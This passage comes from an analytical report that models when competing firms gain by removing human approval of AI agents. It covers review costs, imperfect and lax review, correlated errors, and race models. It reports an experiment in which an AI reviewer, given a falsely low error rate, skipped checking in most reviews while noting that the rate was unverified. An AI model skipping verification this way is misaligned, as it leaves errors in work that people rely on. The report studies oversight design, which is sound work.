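| One third | 67% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Darapaneni and colleagues describe a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost, and they put the best share of actions to leave unreviewed at 0.78. The formula gives that figure when the ratio of harm to review cost is 0.3. At exactly a third it gives 0.67, so the firm should review a third of actions instead of about a fifth. Their other two examples, 0.08 at a ratio of 0.8 and 0 when harm exceeds the review cost, agree with the formula.

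With β = 1.5, reviewing nothing costs least only if harm per action is at most a quarter of the review cost. Partial review helps most when reviewing everything and reviewing nothing cost the same. In the table, this happens when the ratio of harm to review cost is 0.4, and reviewing half the actions then lowers the total cost by 15%. At ratios of 0.3 and 0.8, the best mixture costs only slightly less than the better extreme, so considering only full review or no review adds little cost.

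In a contest, review also lowers the chance of winning because it delays work. When Alder and Birch are level and r is 1, a review that reduces Alder's output by 1% lowers its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. That loss is worth 0.25 if the prize is 100 and 2.5 if the prize is 1,000. A larger prize is therefore a reason to review less, unless errors can forfeit the prize, in which case h also rises with the prize. Catalini and colleagues add that checking becomes more expensive when feedback is slower and few experts can interpret it.

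Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the formula's parameters. The formula also assumes that review catches every error at a constant cost. This assumption conflicts with a rule they borrow from information security, that spending on protection should not exceed about 37% of the expected loss. At a ratio of 0.8, a firm following the formula would spend 0.92 on review to avoid most of a loss of 2, which is 46% of the loss. The rule assumes that each further unit of spending prevents less harm, while the formula lets a firm keep buying perfect reviews at the same price.

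Lijo models imperfect review by asking how long to spend checking each draft. If a draft contains an error, the time needed to find it is random with an average of κ minutes, so the chance of having missed it falls exponentially as checking continues. Finding the error avoids its downstream cost D but requires R minutes of repair. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding the error in that minute, multiplied by D − R, exceeds one minute. The best checking time is therefore

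κ ln(q/q₀), with q₀ = κ/(D − R),

where q is the share of drafts with an error. If q is below q₀, the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, and for less than one minute if 1% are wrong (own calculations from the formula). In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Until agents are reliable enough to need no checking, improving them makes supervised work faster without reducing the share of drafts sent out with an error.

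If review time adjusts to the risk, better agents reduce the autonomy premium because switching would save less time. If Alder keeps a fixed rule that every change waits for an engineer, the delay remains even when there are almost no errors left to find. Alder can only learn that review has become unnecessary by auditing drafts, and it would need 352 in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

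### From a failure to a loss

The harm h itself depends on how often agents fail and on what happens next. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate the expected loss per decision as

P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × average severity.

Better models reduce the first factor, and supervision reduces the second. If every failed output that takes effect causes harm, the second factor is the probability that a failed output takes effect before someone stops it. The formula itself only multiplies probabilities. The framework is "Bayesian" because it uses Bayes' rule to update the second factor as a firm learns from incidents.

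Their invented example is a lender that uses AI to decide on credit applications. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures take effect, so the expected loss is $1,275 per application. With human review, only 15% do, and the expected loss is $225. Switching to autonomy would save the $100 per application spent on review but add $1,050 in expected losses, so it would have to bring in another $950 per application to break even. If the failure rate fell below about 0.29%, review would cost more than it saved (own calculations).

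Srivastava and Sah assume that automation does not change the failure rate. But a firm may test its agents less if it expects human approvers to catch mistakes, and a firm that trusts its automation may also become careless about testing. They score automation by the highest of three measures: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect failures. A firm whose agents decide alone therefore gets the maximum score even if its engineers can stop them within seconds. This score is too coarse to compare firms that have all dropped approvals but monitor their agents differently. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical tests to future work.

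### When the AI does better alone

The calculations so far assume that human involvement reduces errors, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can increase them. In the paper's model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence, and the person combines the two estimates. Overlap is the fraction of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

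Someone who combined the estimates perfectly would allow for the overlap, and the AI alone would never do better than that person. But people often treat two sources as independent when they are not, a mistake known as correlation neglect. An engineer at Alder might conclude from the test results that a change is safe, then become more confident because the agent agrees. The agent relied on the same tests, so she has counted the evidence twice.

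In this model, precision is the inverse of the variance of an estimate's errors. The model also includes what everyone knew beforehand. If this prior knowledge is as precise as the person's own evidence and half the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the AI alone does better once it is about 1.4 times as precise as the person. If a quarter overlaps, it has to be about 2.6 times as precise. If more than three quarters overlaps, it does better as soon as it is more precise than the person (own calculations from the paper's formulas). When the overlap is more than half, a weak AI also makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without it.

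If supervision adds errors, the net premium can exceed the gross premium. Suppose Alder's agents get 10% of tasks wrong when autonomous and 15% when supervised, and each error subtracts four tasks' worth of output. Net output is then 1.2 with autonomous agents and 0.4 with supervised ones, a net premium of 200%.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone must eventually win if AI improves and people do not learn to use it better, but in their model this also requires the AI to have access to enough evidence. If the key evidence is an unrecorded conversation with the customer, the AI's precision may stop rising before it reaches the threshold. The model also describes blending two estimates, whereas an approver can block an action without replacing it. Its results are therefore most relevant when engineers edit or overrule an agent's work, and less relevant when they only stop obvious disasters.

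### Rare, correlated and unchecked errors

An average error rate can hide very different risks. Suppose one autonomous task in 1,000 is wrong, but each error loses the value of 400 tasks. Net output is still 1.2, as in the first example. Yet if Alder tries autonomous agents on 100 tasks, it has a 90% chance of seeing no errors and concluding that its net premium is 100%. Alder would have to audit about 3,000 tasks without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000.

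Bankruptcy also limits how much of a severe loss a firm bears. The trading firm Knight Capital, which Srivastava and Sah use as a case study, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 and nearly exhausted its capital. If Alder would go bankrupt after losing the value of 100 tasks, its own expected loss would be 0.1 per task instead of 0.4, and its net premium would be 80%. Creditors and customers would bear the rest of the loss.

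Errors may also be correlated, because copies of the same agent can make the same mistake. If errors are independent, about ten of every 100 autonomous tasks are wrong, and Alder's chance of winning at r = 1 is about 54.5%. Suppose instead that all 100 tasks are wrong one time in ten and none are wrong otherwise, which gives the same average error rate. Alder then has a 66.7% chance of winning when no tasks are wrong and no chance when all are, or 60% overall. This is higher than with independent errors because output cannot fall below zero, but when every task is wrong, Alder loses the contest and still has 300 tasks' worth of repairs to do.

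Correlated errors also weaken review. If two reviewers each miss 15% of errors, 2.25% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 15% do when they overlook the same things. A second copy of the model that did the work may therefore be a poor reviewer. Long chains of agents can also lose track of the original intent. In an illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, each agent loses 3% of the intent that reaches it, so a chain of ten loses 26%.

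Approvers may also stop checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that this can be rational for a worker who bears only part of the employer's loss. In their illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker has much less reason to look for errors. A tiny difference in two workers' ability to verify can also lead one to do a task by hand and the other to hand it to the AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly says that shallow code review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, and that reviewers' capacity does not grow when agents produce more code.

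Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could check nine figures in a financial brief against company filings. In 40 reviews, Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. It checked nothing in 29 of those reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it checked at least one figure every time, and no errors remained in the final briefs. Telling it to treat the 3% rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment involved only one model, whose instructions stated the costs of checking, so it is not direct evidence about human approvers.

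People who check an agent's work can still miss errors. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read logs of an agent's steps overlooked small but consequential errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic benchmark results can also lead users to trust an agent too much and check less or not at all.

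Poor review raises the net premium towards the gross premium. If Alder's approvers catch all the errors that would otherwise affect 10% of tasks, the net premium is 20%, ignoring the cost of their time. If they catch half, supervised net output is 0.8 and the net premium is 50%. If they catch none, errors reduce supervised and autonomous output by the same proportion, and the net premium equals the gross premium of 100%. But if they catch none because they accept every change within seconds, they hardly delay the agents, and autonomous output would no longer be twice supervised output.

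## How large the edge must be when errors hurt only the actor who makes them

The net premium measures how much more work Alder would get done after repairing its agents' mistakes. Whether Alder should switch depends on how much the extra work improves its chance of winning, and on the costs of errors beyond lost output, such as compensation and cleanup. The simplest case has two equally strong firms, a fixed prize, and errors that harm only the firm whose agents make them. The thresholds and the figures for Alder and Birch in this section are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

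### The threshold for two equal firms

Set the prize to 1. While both firms keep approvals, each can expect half of it. If Alder alone switches and its net output becomes g times what it was, its odds rise from 1 to gʳ, where r is the contest's decisiveness. Calling this odds multiplier x, Alder's chance of winning becomes x/(1 + x). Alder also pays L, the extra expected cost of errors as a fraction of the prize. Switching is worthwhile if

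x/(1 + x) − L > 1/2.

Solving for x gives the condition

gʳ > (1 + 2L)/(1 − 2L).

If errors cost 5% of the prize, the right-hand side is 1.1/0.9, or 1.22. With r = 1, Alder should therefore switch if autonomous agents raise its net output by more than 22%. The table gives the threshold premium for other values.

| Private error cost (L) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0.8% |
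| 0.05 | 49% | 22% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 125% | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 444% | 133% | 53% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 8,000% | 800% | 200% | 55% |
| 0.5 or more | None suffices | None suffices | None suffices | None suffices |

For small error costs, the threshold is roughly 4L/r because, as shown earlier, 1% more output than an equal rival adds r/4 of a percentage point to a firm's chance of winning. To regain the five points it loses to errors, Alder needs about 20% more output if r is 1 and about 4% if r is 5. The approximation fails at high error costs because each further increase in output adds less to the chance of winning. At L = 0.5, no premium is enough, since a firm that already expects half the prize can gain at most the other half.

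In the earlier example, where errors took away 8 points out of 100, a lone switcher needed a 58% chance of winning to break even. That requires a premium of 38% if r is 1 and 18% if r is 2.

Because L is a fraction of the prize, the same errors can justify restraint in one contest and not in another. Suppose r is 1 and switching would add $50,000 to Alder's expected bills. If the customer is worth $5 million, a premium of 4% is enough to justify switching. The threshold rises to 22% for a customer worth $1 million and 50% for one worth $500,000. If the customer is worth $100,000, Alder should keep its approvals however productive the agents are.

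The threshold applies to the net premium, so the gross premium must be larger. If 5% of autonomous tasks are wrong and each wrong task subtracts four tasks' worth of output, Alder keeps 80% of its gross output. A net premium of 22% then requires a gross premium of 53%, assuming supervised work has no errors. If Alder would dismiss its approvers instead of giving them other work, it should subtract their wages from L. If those wages exceed the cost of errors by 2% of the prize, L is −0.02, and at r = 1 Alder gains from switching even if its output falls by up to 7%.

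### Why the rival's choice does not matter

If Birch has already switched, Alder has a chance of 1/(1 + x) with approvals and 1/2 without them. Following is therefore worthwhile if

1/2 − L > 1/(1 + x),

which again gives x > (1 + 2L)/(1 − 2L). A firm that switches first moves from an even contest to one in which it is ahead. A firm that follows moves from being behind to an even contest. The two moves add the same amount to its chance of winning, because the firms' chances always sum to 1, and errors cost the same in both cases.

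Alder therefore doesn't need to predict what Birch will do. News that Birch has switched should change Alder's decision only if it reveals something about productivity or errors, for instance that Birch's agents made fewer mistakes than Alder expected. The two thresholds are exactly equal only when the firms are evenly matched. With L = 0.05 and r = 1, if Alder's chance of winning at equal output were 40%, it would need a premium of 23% to switch first and 24% to follow.

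As in the earlier example where each firm pays for its own errors, both can end up worse off than if neither had switched. With a premium of 30% and L = 0.05, each firm gains 1.5 points out of 100 by switching, whatever the other does. But if both switch, the premiums cancel out and each firm loses its error cost, ending with 45 points instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the prize being fixed. If autonomous agents help both firms build better programs and the customer pays more for them, both firms may gain. At L = 0.05, mutual switching leaves the firms better off if it increases the total prize by more than 10%. The customer may benefit even when the firms do not.

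Firms that compete repeatedly have another reason for restraint, because a rival can respond in later contests if they switch. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) studies rivals who hold back without a formal agreement, each expecting that if it stops holding back, the other will too. The paper finds that this restraint is easier to sustain in noisier contests and harder when the prize is larger.

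The threshold model gives the same pattern. With a premium of 50%, r = 1 and L = 0.05, Alder gains 5 points once by switching first, after paying for errors, then loses 5 points in every later contest once Birch has followed. Restraint is stable if Alder values a point in the next contest at half a point today or more. If the prize doubles and errors cost the same amount, Alder must value that point at three quarters of a point today or more. If r is 0.5, the immediate gain almost disappears and even a very impatient firm should hold back. These results assume that Birch can tell when Alder has switched.

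### The same condition in a model of cheating

A published condition for cheating in contests has the same form. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, model two teams, each with a contestant who exerts effort and a manager who does not, such as an athlete and a coach. The teams divide a prize by the ratio form with r = 1. Cheating multiplies the effectiveness of a contestant's effort by δ, but an audit may detect it and impose a fine. If the manager bears the same fraction of the fine as he receives of the prize, he is indifferent to cheating when the expected fine, as a fraction of the prize, equals

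(δ − 1)/(2(1 + δ)).

Replacing δ with g and the expected fine with L turns this into the threshold formula for r = 1. Wu and Bayer use it to find the fine that deters a given form of cheating, whereas Alder knows its error cost and needs to find the premium that would justify it. In Wu and Bayer's model, too, the manager's best choice does not depend on whether the other team cheats.

Wu and Bayer then tested the model at the University of Adelaide. Teams of two competed for a prize of 90 experimental units, facing the same opponents for 20 rounds. In each round, both members said whether their team should cheat, and the computer randomly picked whose choice to follow. Cheating doubled the effectiveness of effort (a premium of 100%), and audits caught it a quarter of the time. The table covers the sessions in which managers bore their share of the fine. Its cost and threshold columns restate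 the experiment in terms of L and the switching threshold.

| Fine | Expected fine as a fraction of the prize | Threshold premium | Managers predicted to choose cheating | Managers' choices to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.18 | 113% | 0% | 56% |
| 55 | 0.15 | 88% | 100% | 62% |
| 40 | 0.11 | 57% | 100% | 74% |

Managers chose to cheat more often when the threshold was lower, but cheating did not jump where the theory predicts. Wu and Bayer found no significant difference in managers' behaviour between the two higher fines, and they added the sessions with the lowest fine only after seeing the first results. In the main sessions, managers chose not to cheat about a fifth of the time even when they paid none of the fine. Some participants may have misjudged the odds or disliked cheating as such. If firms decide similarly, some will not switch when the premium is slightly above the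 threshold, and others will switch when it is below. A firm with accountants and months to decide may calculate better than a student in a laboratory, but it will know the premium and the cost of errors less exactly.

### Noise, effort and more rivals

The 22% threshold assumes a particular formula, fixed effort and a single rival. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions. Errors cost 5% of the whole prize in every row except the last.

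| Contest | Premium needed to switch first | Premium needed to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, ratio form with r = 1 | 22% | 22% |
| Best performance wins, luck multiplies output by 0.5 to 1.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Best performance wins, luck multiplies output by 0 to 2 | 11% | 11% |
| Difference form with k = 1, supervised output of 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Difference form with k = 1, supervised output of 10 | 2% | 2% |
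| Ratio form with r = 1, firms adjust their effort | 21% | 24% |
| Five firms, r = 1, errors cost 5% of the whole prize | 33% | 35% to 42% |
| Five firms, r = 1, errors cost 10% of one firm's equal share | 13% | 13% to 14% |

The two tournaments model luck as in the experiment by Cason and colleagues. When luck multiplies output by a number from 0 to 2, a firm with g times its rival's output wins with probability 1 − 1/(2g), which reaches 55% at g = 1.11. With the narrower range of luck, half that premium is enough. Without luck, any lead would win the whole prize, so Alder should switch for any net premium, however small, as long as errors cost less than half the prize.

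In all of these two-firm contests with fixed effort, the threshold is the premium that gives a lone switcher a 1/2 + L chance of winning. The contest formula and the amount of luck determine how much extra output the switcher needs to reach that chance. In the difference form, the extra output needed is an absolute amount, so the threshold premium shrinks as both firms become more productive. Better AI models could then induce restrained firms to switch even if the percentage premium and L stayed the same.

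Firms may also adjust their effort after seeing whether their rival has switched. Wu and Bayer's equations for contestants cover this case. When two firms are level at r = 1, each spends a quarter of the prize on effort and keeps a quarter. When one has an edge, both spend slightly less, because the leader needs less effort to stay ahead and the other firm has less chance of catching up.

A firm that switches first therefore improves its chance of winning and spends less effort. At a premium of 21%, its chance rises by 4.8 points and its spending falls by 0.2, which together cover the 5-point cost of errors. A firm that follows spends more, because its switch makes the contest even again. At 24%, its chance rises by 5.3 points and its spending by 0.3, so the net gain again covers the cost of errors. If the premium lies between 21% and 24%, one firm switches and the other keeps its approvals.

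The difference between leading and following is much larger when errors cause large losses. A follower can gain at most a quarter of the prize, which is what it would keep in an even contest, so it should never follow if L is above 0.25. At L = 0.3, the first firm should still switch if the premium is about 187%. In the laboratory, contestants spent more effort than these equations predict, and the excess was largest when both teams cheated. If firms do the same, they would lose more than L when both switch.

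With five firms, the required premium depends on whether L, the cost of errors, is held fixed as a share of the whole prize or of one firm's expected winnings. If errors cost 5% of the whole prize, they take a quarter of the 20% that each firm can expect, so the premium has to be larger than with two firms. With two firms, that 5% is 10% of one firm's half. If errors also cost 10% of a one-fifth share, which is 2% of the whole prize, the required premium falls to 13%, lower than with two firms. This is because a firm with a smaller share has more of the prize left to win from others, so a given premium increases its share by a larger percentage.

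Measuring the cost of errors against the whole prize makes sense when that cost is fixed, such as a minimum legal penalty, while measuring it against one firm's share makes sense when it grows with the firm's sales, such as refunds to its own customers. More competition can therefore make restraint easier or harder to sustain, depending on which kind of cost errors impose.

Each firm that switches also makes switching less attractive to the rest. If errors cost 5% of the whole prize, the first firm switches at a premium of 33%, the second at 35%, the third at 37%, the fourth at 39% and the last at 42%. At a premium of 36%, two firms would use autonomous agents and three would keep approvals, even though all five are identical. If errors cost a fifth of the prize or more, the last firm should keep approvals at any premium, because it has only a fifth of the prize to gain by switching.

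### When a failure forfeits the prize

So far, the cost of errors has been the same whether or not Alder wins. Suppose the only drawback of switching is a 10% chance that a firm's agents fail so badly that the customer refuses to buy from it. A firm that has switched needs a 55.6% chance of winning the contest to have a 50% chance of keeping the prize. If Birch keeps approvals, switching has to raise Alder's odds of winning by a factor of 1.25.

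If Birch has already switched, Alder's decision depends on whether the customer, after its chosen firm fails, buys from the other firm or abandons the project. The third row of the table covers firms that use copies of the same agent, which always fail together.

| What happens to a forfeited prize | Odds multiplier needed to switch first | Odds multiplier needed to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives it | 1.25 | 1.22 |
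| The other firm receives it unless it has failed too, and failures are independent | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| The other firm receives it unless it has failed too, and both firms' agents fail together | 1.25 | 1.57 |

When nobody receives a forfeited prize, a firm needs a smaller edge to follow than to switch first because, as in the earlier example of a failure that destroys the prize for both firms, a follower puts a smaller chance of winning at risk. A 10% risk of forfeiting the prize lowers a follower's 50% chance of winning by five percentage points, so the follower's threshold is the same as at L = 0.05. If the multiplier is 1.24, neither firm should switch first, but if one does, perhaps because it underestimates the risk, the other should follow. Mutual restraint and mutual switching are both stable at this multiplier, so one firm's switch can lead to both switching.

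If the prize goes to the other firm when one firm's agents fail, restraint becomes more valuable after a rival has switched. If Birch's agents fail, Alder gets the customer for certain, provided its own work is intact. Alder would put that gain at risk by switching too. With a multiplier of 1.26, one firm switches, but the other does better by waiting and does not follow.

The windfall matters most when both firms would use the same AI model. If Alder also switched, its agents would fail at the same time as Birch's, so Alder would miss the prize that Birch's failure would otherwise have given it. With r = 1, the premium Alder needs to follow Birch rises in this case from 28% to 57%. A firm whose rivals all depend on one model may therefore profit from keeping human approval.

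In *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Curry and Mongrain conclude that the return to cheating depends on who else cheats, so the same tournament can have several equilibria. Awarding first prize to the best performer who did not cheat reduces this problem. For AI agents, the corresponding rule would have a customer name a runner-up in advance and transfer the contract to it if the winner has a serious failure.

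At a 10% risk of failure, the rule for who receives a forfeited prize matters only over narrow ranges of the multiplier. At a 30% risk, a firm needs a multiplier of 2.5 to switch first. A follower needs 1.86 if nobody receives the forfeited prize and 3.52 if an independent survivor does. Between those two values, the rule can decide whether a second firm follows the first.

### A race won by the fastest

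In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a developer that suffers a setback also loses its winnings, but speed alone decides who wins. Developers race to complete W rounds of work and achieve "AI supremacy" in some field. A safe developer takes precautions at a cost c per round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and advances at a speed s greater than 1. The first to finish receives a large prize B, and developers who finish together share it.

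In each round, the developers also divide a smaller benefit b in proportion to their speeds. If an unsafe developer is found out, it receives no benefit for that round. An unsafe developer also has a probability p of a setback that destroys all its winnings. If it is unsafe only part of the time, this risk is proportionally smaller. Han and colleagues include developers that are always safe, developers that are always unsafe, and conditional developers, which start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

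The length of the race determines which rewards matter. In the main examples, the prize for winning (B) is 10,000 and the smaller benefit (b) is 4 per round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the smaller benefits hardly count. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the smaller benefits are almost all that matters.

Han and colleagues measure average winnings per round, so an unsafe developer gains both by winning and by finishing sooner. In a short race, two safe developers each receive half the prize at normal speed. Two unsafe ones each receive half of it s times as fast, if they avoid a setback. Their average winnings are therefore s(1 − p) times those of safe developers, and mutual safety is better for both if

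p > 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues then simulate a population in which developers imitate those who earn more. In a short race, safe behaviour spreads if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The factor of three comes from comparing the strategies against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer receives half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer receives the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Before allowing for speed and setbacks, the unsafe developer's total is three times the safe developer's.

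The two conditions can also be written as thresholds for the speed s. Both developers gain from being unsafe together if s exceeds 1/(1 − p), and unsafe behaviour spreads if s exceeds 1/(3(1 − p)). The table gives the extra speed required. The column for long races uses the paper's example values of c = 1 and b = 4, assumes that no unsafe developer is caught, and compares always-safe developers with always-unsafe ones.

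| Risk of a setback | Extra speed at which mutual unsafety pays in a short race | Extra speed at which unsafe behaviour spreads in a short race | Extra speed at which unsafe behaviour spreads in a long race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Any | Any |
| 60% | 150% | Any | 33% |
| 70% | 233% | 11% | 89% |
| 80% | 400% | 67% | 200% |
| 90% | 900% | 233% | 533% |

In a short race, any extra speed is enough for unsafe behaviour to spread if the risk of a setback is below two thirds. Equally fast firms split the prize, but even a slightly faster firm takes all of it and leaves its rival with nothing. In the ratio form with r = 1, a firm facing a 40% risk of forfeiting the prize would need five times its rival's output to gain by switching first. With r = 5, it would still need 38% more output than its rival.

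Han and colleagues find that with an edge of 50%, unsafe behaviour spreads at risks up to about 78%, although both developers would be better off if both were safe at any risk above 33%. They call the range between these figures the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful there. Below 33%, forcing developers to be safe would lower their average winnings. This comparison counts only the developers' own winnings, so we can infer little from it about whether regulation would benefit anyone else.

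The model's condition for unsafe behaviour to spread differs from the threshold at which being unsafe is a developer's best response. In a short race, a developer facing a safe rival gains from being unsafe if s exceeds 1/(2(1 − p)). Against an unsafe rival, it gains from being unsafe at almost any risk, since a safe developer is certain to lose the prize. Suppose the risk p is 70% and the speed edge is 50% (s = 1.5). A developer then does best by matching its rival, so two safe developers would both stay safe and two unsafe developers would both stay unsafe. In the simulated population, however, developers sometimes try the other strategy, and over time unsafe behaviour becomes more common than safe behaviour.

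The effect is stronger with more competitors. With five teams and the same 50% speed edge, Han and colleagues find that safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 94%. A single unsafe team takes the whole prize from four safe ones. If the risk is below about 91%, any speed edge is enough for unsafe behaviour to spread.

Being found out matters more in a long race. An unsafe developer who is found out loses that round's benefit, and these benefits are trivial beside the prize in a short race but make up most of a developer's earnings in a long one. With the paper's example values and a speed edge of 50%, developers who are always safe do better than unsafe ones if unsafe rounds are found out half the time, even with no risk of a setback. Conditional developers also help when detection is weak, because an unsafe developer can exploit them for only one round. They do better than always-unsafe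 developers once the risk of a setback exceeds 25%, even if nobody is ever found out.

People in the experiment on falling behind took into account their rival's last move as well as their position in the race. In Han's basic model, every competitor meets every other, but real competitors do not all meet. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. The results hardly change when every developer has the same number of neighbours, but unsafe behaviour becomes less common for almost all speeds and risks when a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Thresholds for a typical competitor may therefore overstate how far unsafe behaviour spreads in an industry with a few dominant firms.

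In Han's main model, a setback harms only the unsafe developer, whereas two firms share the risk of disaster in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised by Gan. Han and colleagues also try a version in which a setback destroys part or all of a safe rival's winnings. The conditions for a short race do not change, because a safe developer competing with a faster one has almost nothing to lose. In a long race the safe developer does have something to lose, and unsafe behaviour becomes more common because being careful no longer protects it from a rival's failure.

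## How large the edge must be when a failure harms everyone

If Birch's agents could cause a disaster that ruins both firms, Alder could avoid adding to the danger by keeping its approvals, but it could not protect itself. Models of races to build very powerful AI usually include this kind of shared harm, with laboratories or states in place of software firms. Competitors in these models choose between careful and fast development, which differs somewhat from deciding whether people approve an agent's actions. In both choices, though, a competitor can accept a higher chance of failure in return for a better chance of winning. The thresholds and worked figures in this section are this report's own calculations from the published formulas, unless a source is named.

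### Trading safety for speed

The best-known of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

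A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ points, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cost is an extra point of risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

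s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1. With more teams, each wins less often and so bears the extra risk less often, but it gains as much as before by cutting safety. This is why extra competitors make the race more dangerous.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It chooses s = Δ/e, which is just low enough to keep the second team from undercutting it, or full safety if Δ exceeds e. Two teams that know they are equal take no precautions, because either could win for certain by being slightly less careful than the other. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 2, meaning the range of capabilities is twice what a team gives up for full safety.

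| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information usually raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety is to their advantage. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, while teams that know everyone's capability take risks when the race is close. Adding teams can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is seldom weak enough to gamble.

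*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by developers to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing matter less because the winner keeps less of the prize. If the teams value the donations as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity. With two teams, full information and enmity of 1, the risk falls from 42% to 23%.

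In Armstrong's model, a team gains a fixed amount of score for each unit of safety it gives up. A model used to find a switching threshold must treat risk and the gain in output as separate variables, because autonomous agents could be much riskier and only slightly more productive, or the reverse.

### Two states that can race or pause

Roussel's two thresholds, introduced at the start, are values of the cost of losing control. We can also solve the same equations for the edge that would justify switching. In the 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues, each of two states either pauses work on superintelligence or races. A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe gives both states −C. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, where s is 1 for a state that pauses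 and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing one.

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, according to the difference form. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp((1 − s)/σ), where σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues plot σ at 0.1 and 0.2, which gives odds multipliers of 4.48 and 2.12. The risk and σ therefore determine the edge in their model. To find a switching threshold, we instead let the odds multiplier x take any value.

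Take two equal actors and W = 1. If neither races, each can expect 1/2. An actor that switches first wins with probability x/(1 + x), and its win is worth s − (1 − s)C on average. Switching first therefore pays if

x/(1 + x) × [s − (1 − s)C] > 1/2, or x > 1/[1 − 2(1 − s)(1 + C)].

If the rival has already switched, an actor that follows shares an even contest in which either winner may cause a catastrophe. It can expect s/2 − (1 − s)C. An actor that stays restrained can expect 1/(1 + x) from winning, minus (1 − s)C whenever the rival wins. Following pays if

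x > 1 + 2(1 − s)(1 + C)/s.

For other values of W, (1 + C)/W replaces 1 + C in both conditions, so halving the winner's advantage has the same effect as doubling 1 + C. The table uses s = 0.85 and W = 1 and converts the multipliers into output premiums for two values of the decisiveness r.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Multiplier to switch first | Premium at r = 1 | Premium at r = 5 | Multiplier to follow | Premium at r = 1 | Premium at r = 5 |
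|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 43% | 7% | 1.35 | 35% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 150% | 20% | 1.71 | 71% | 11% |
| 2 | 10 | 900% | 58% | 2.06 | 106% | 16% |
| 5 | None suffices | None suffices | None suffices | 3.12 | 212% | 26% |

Equal firms needed the same edge to switch first as to switch second when error costs were private, but when the harm is shared, switching second takes a smaller edge, and the difference grows with C. If x is 2.5, the first actor to switch raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10.7%. The second raises it only from 10.7% to 15%, because its rival would probably have won and might have caused the catastrophe anyway. Staying restrained would have protected the second actor only if it had won despite its rival's edge.

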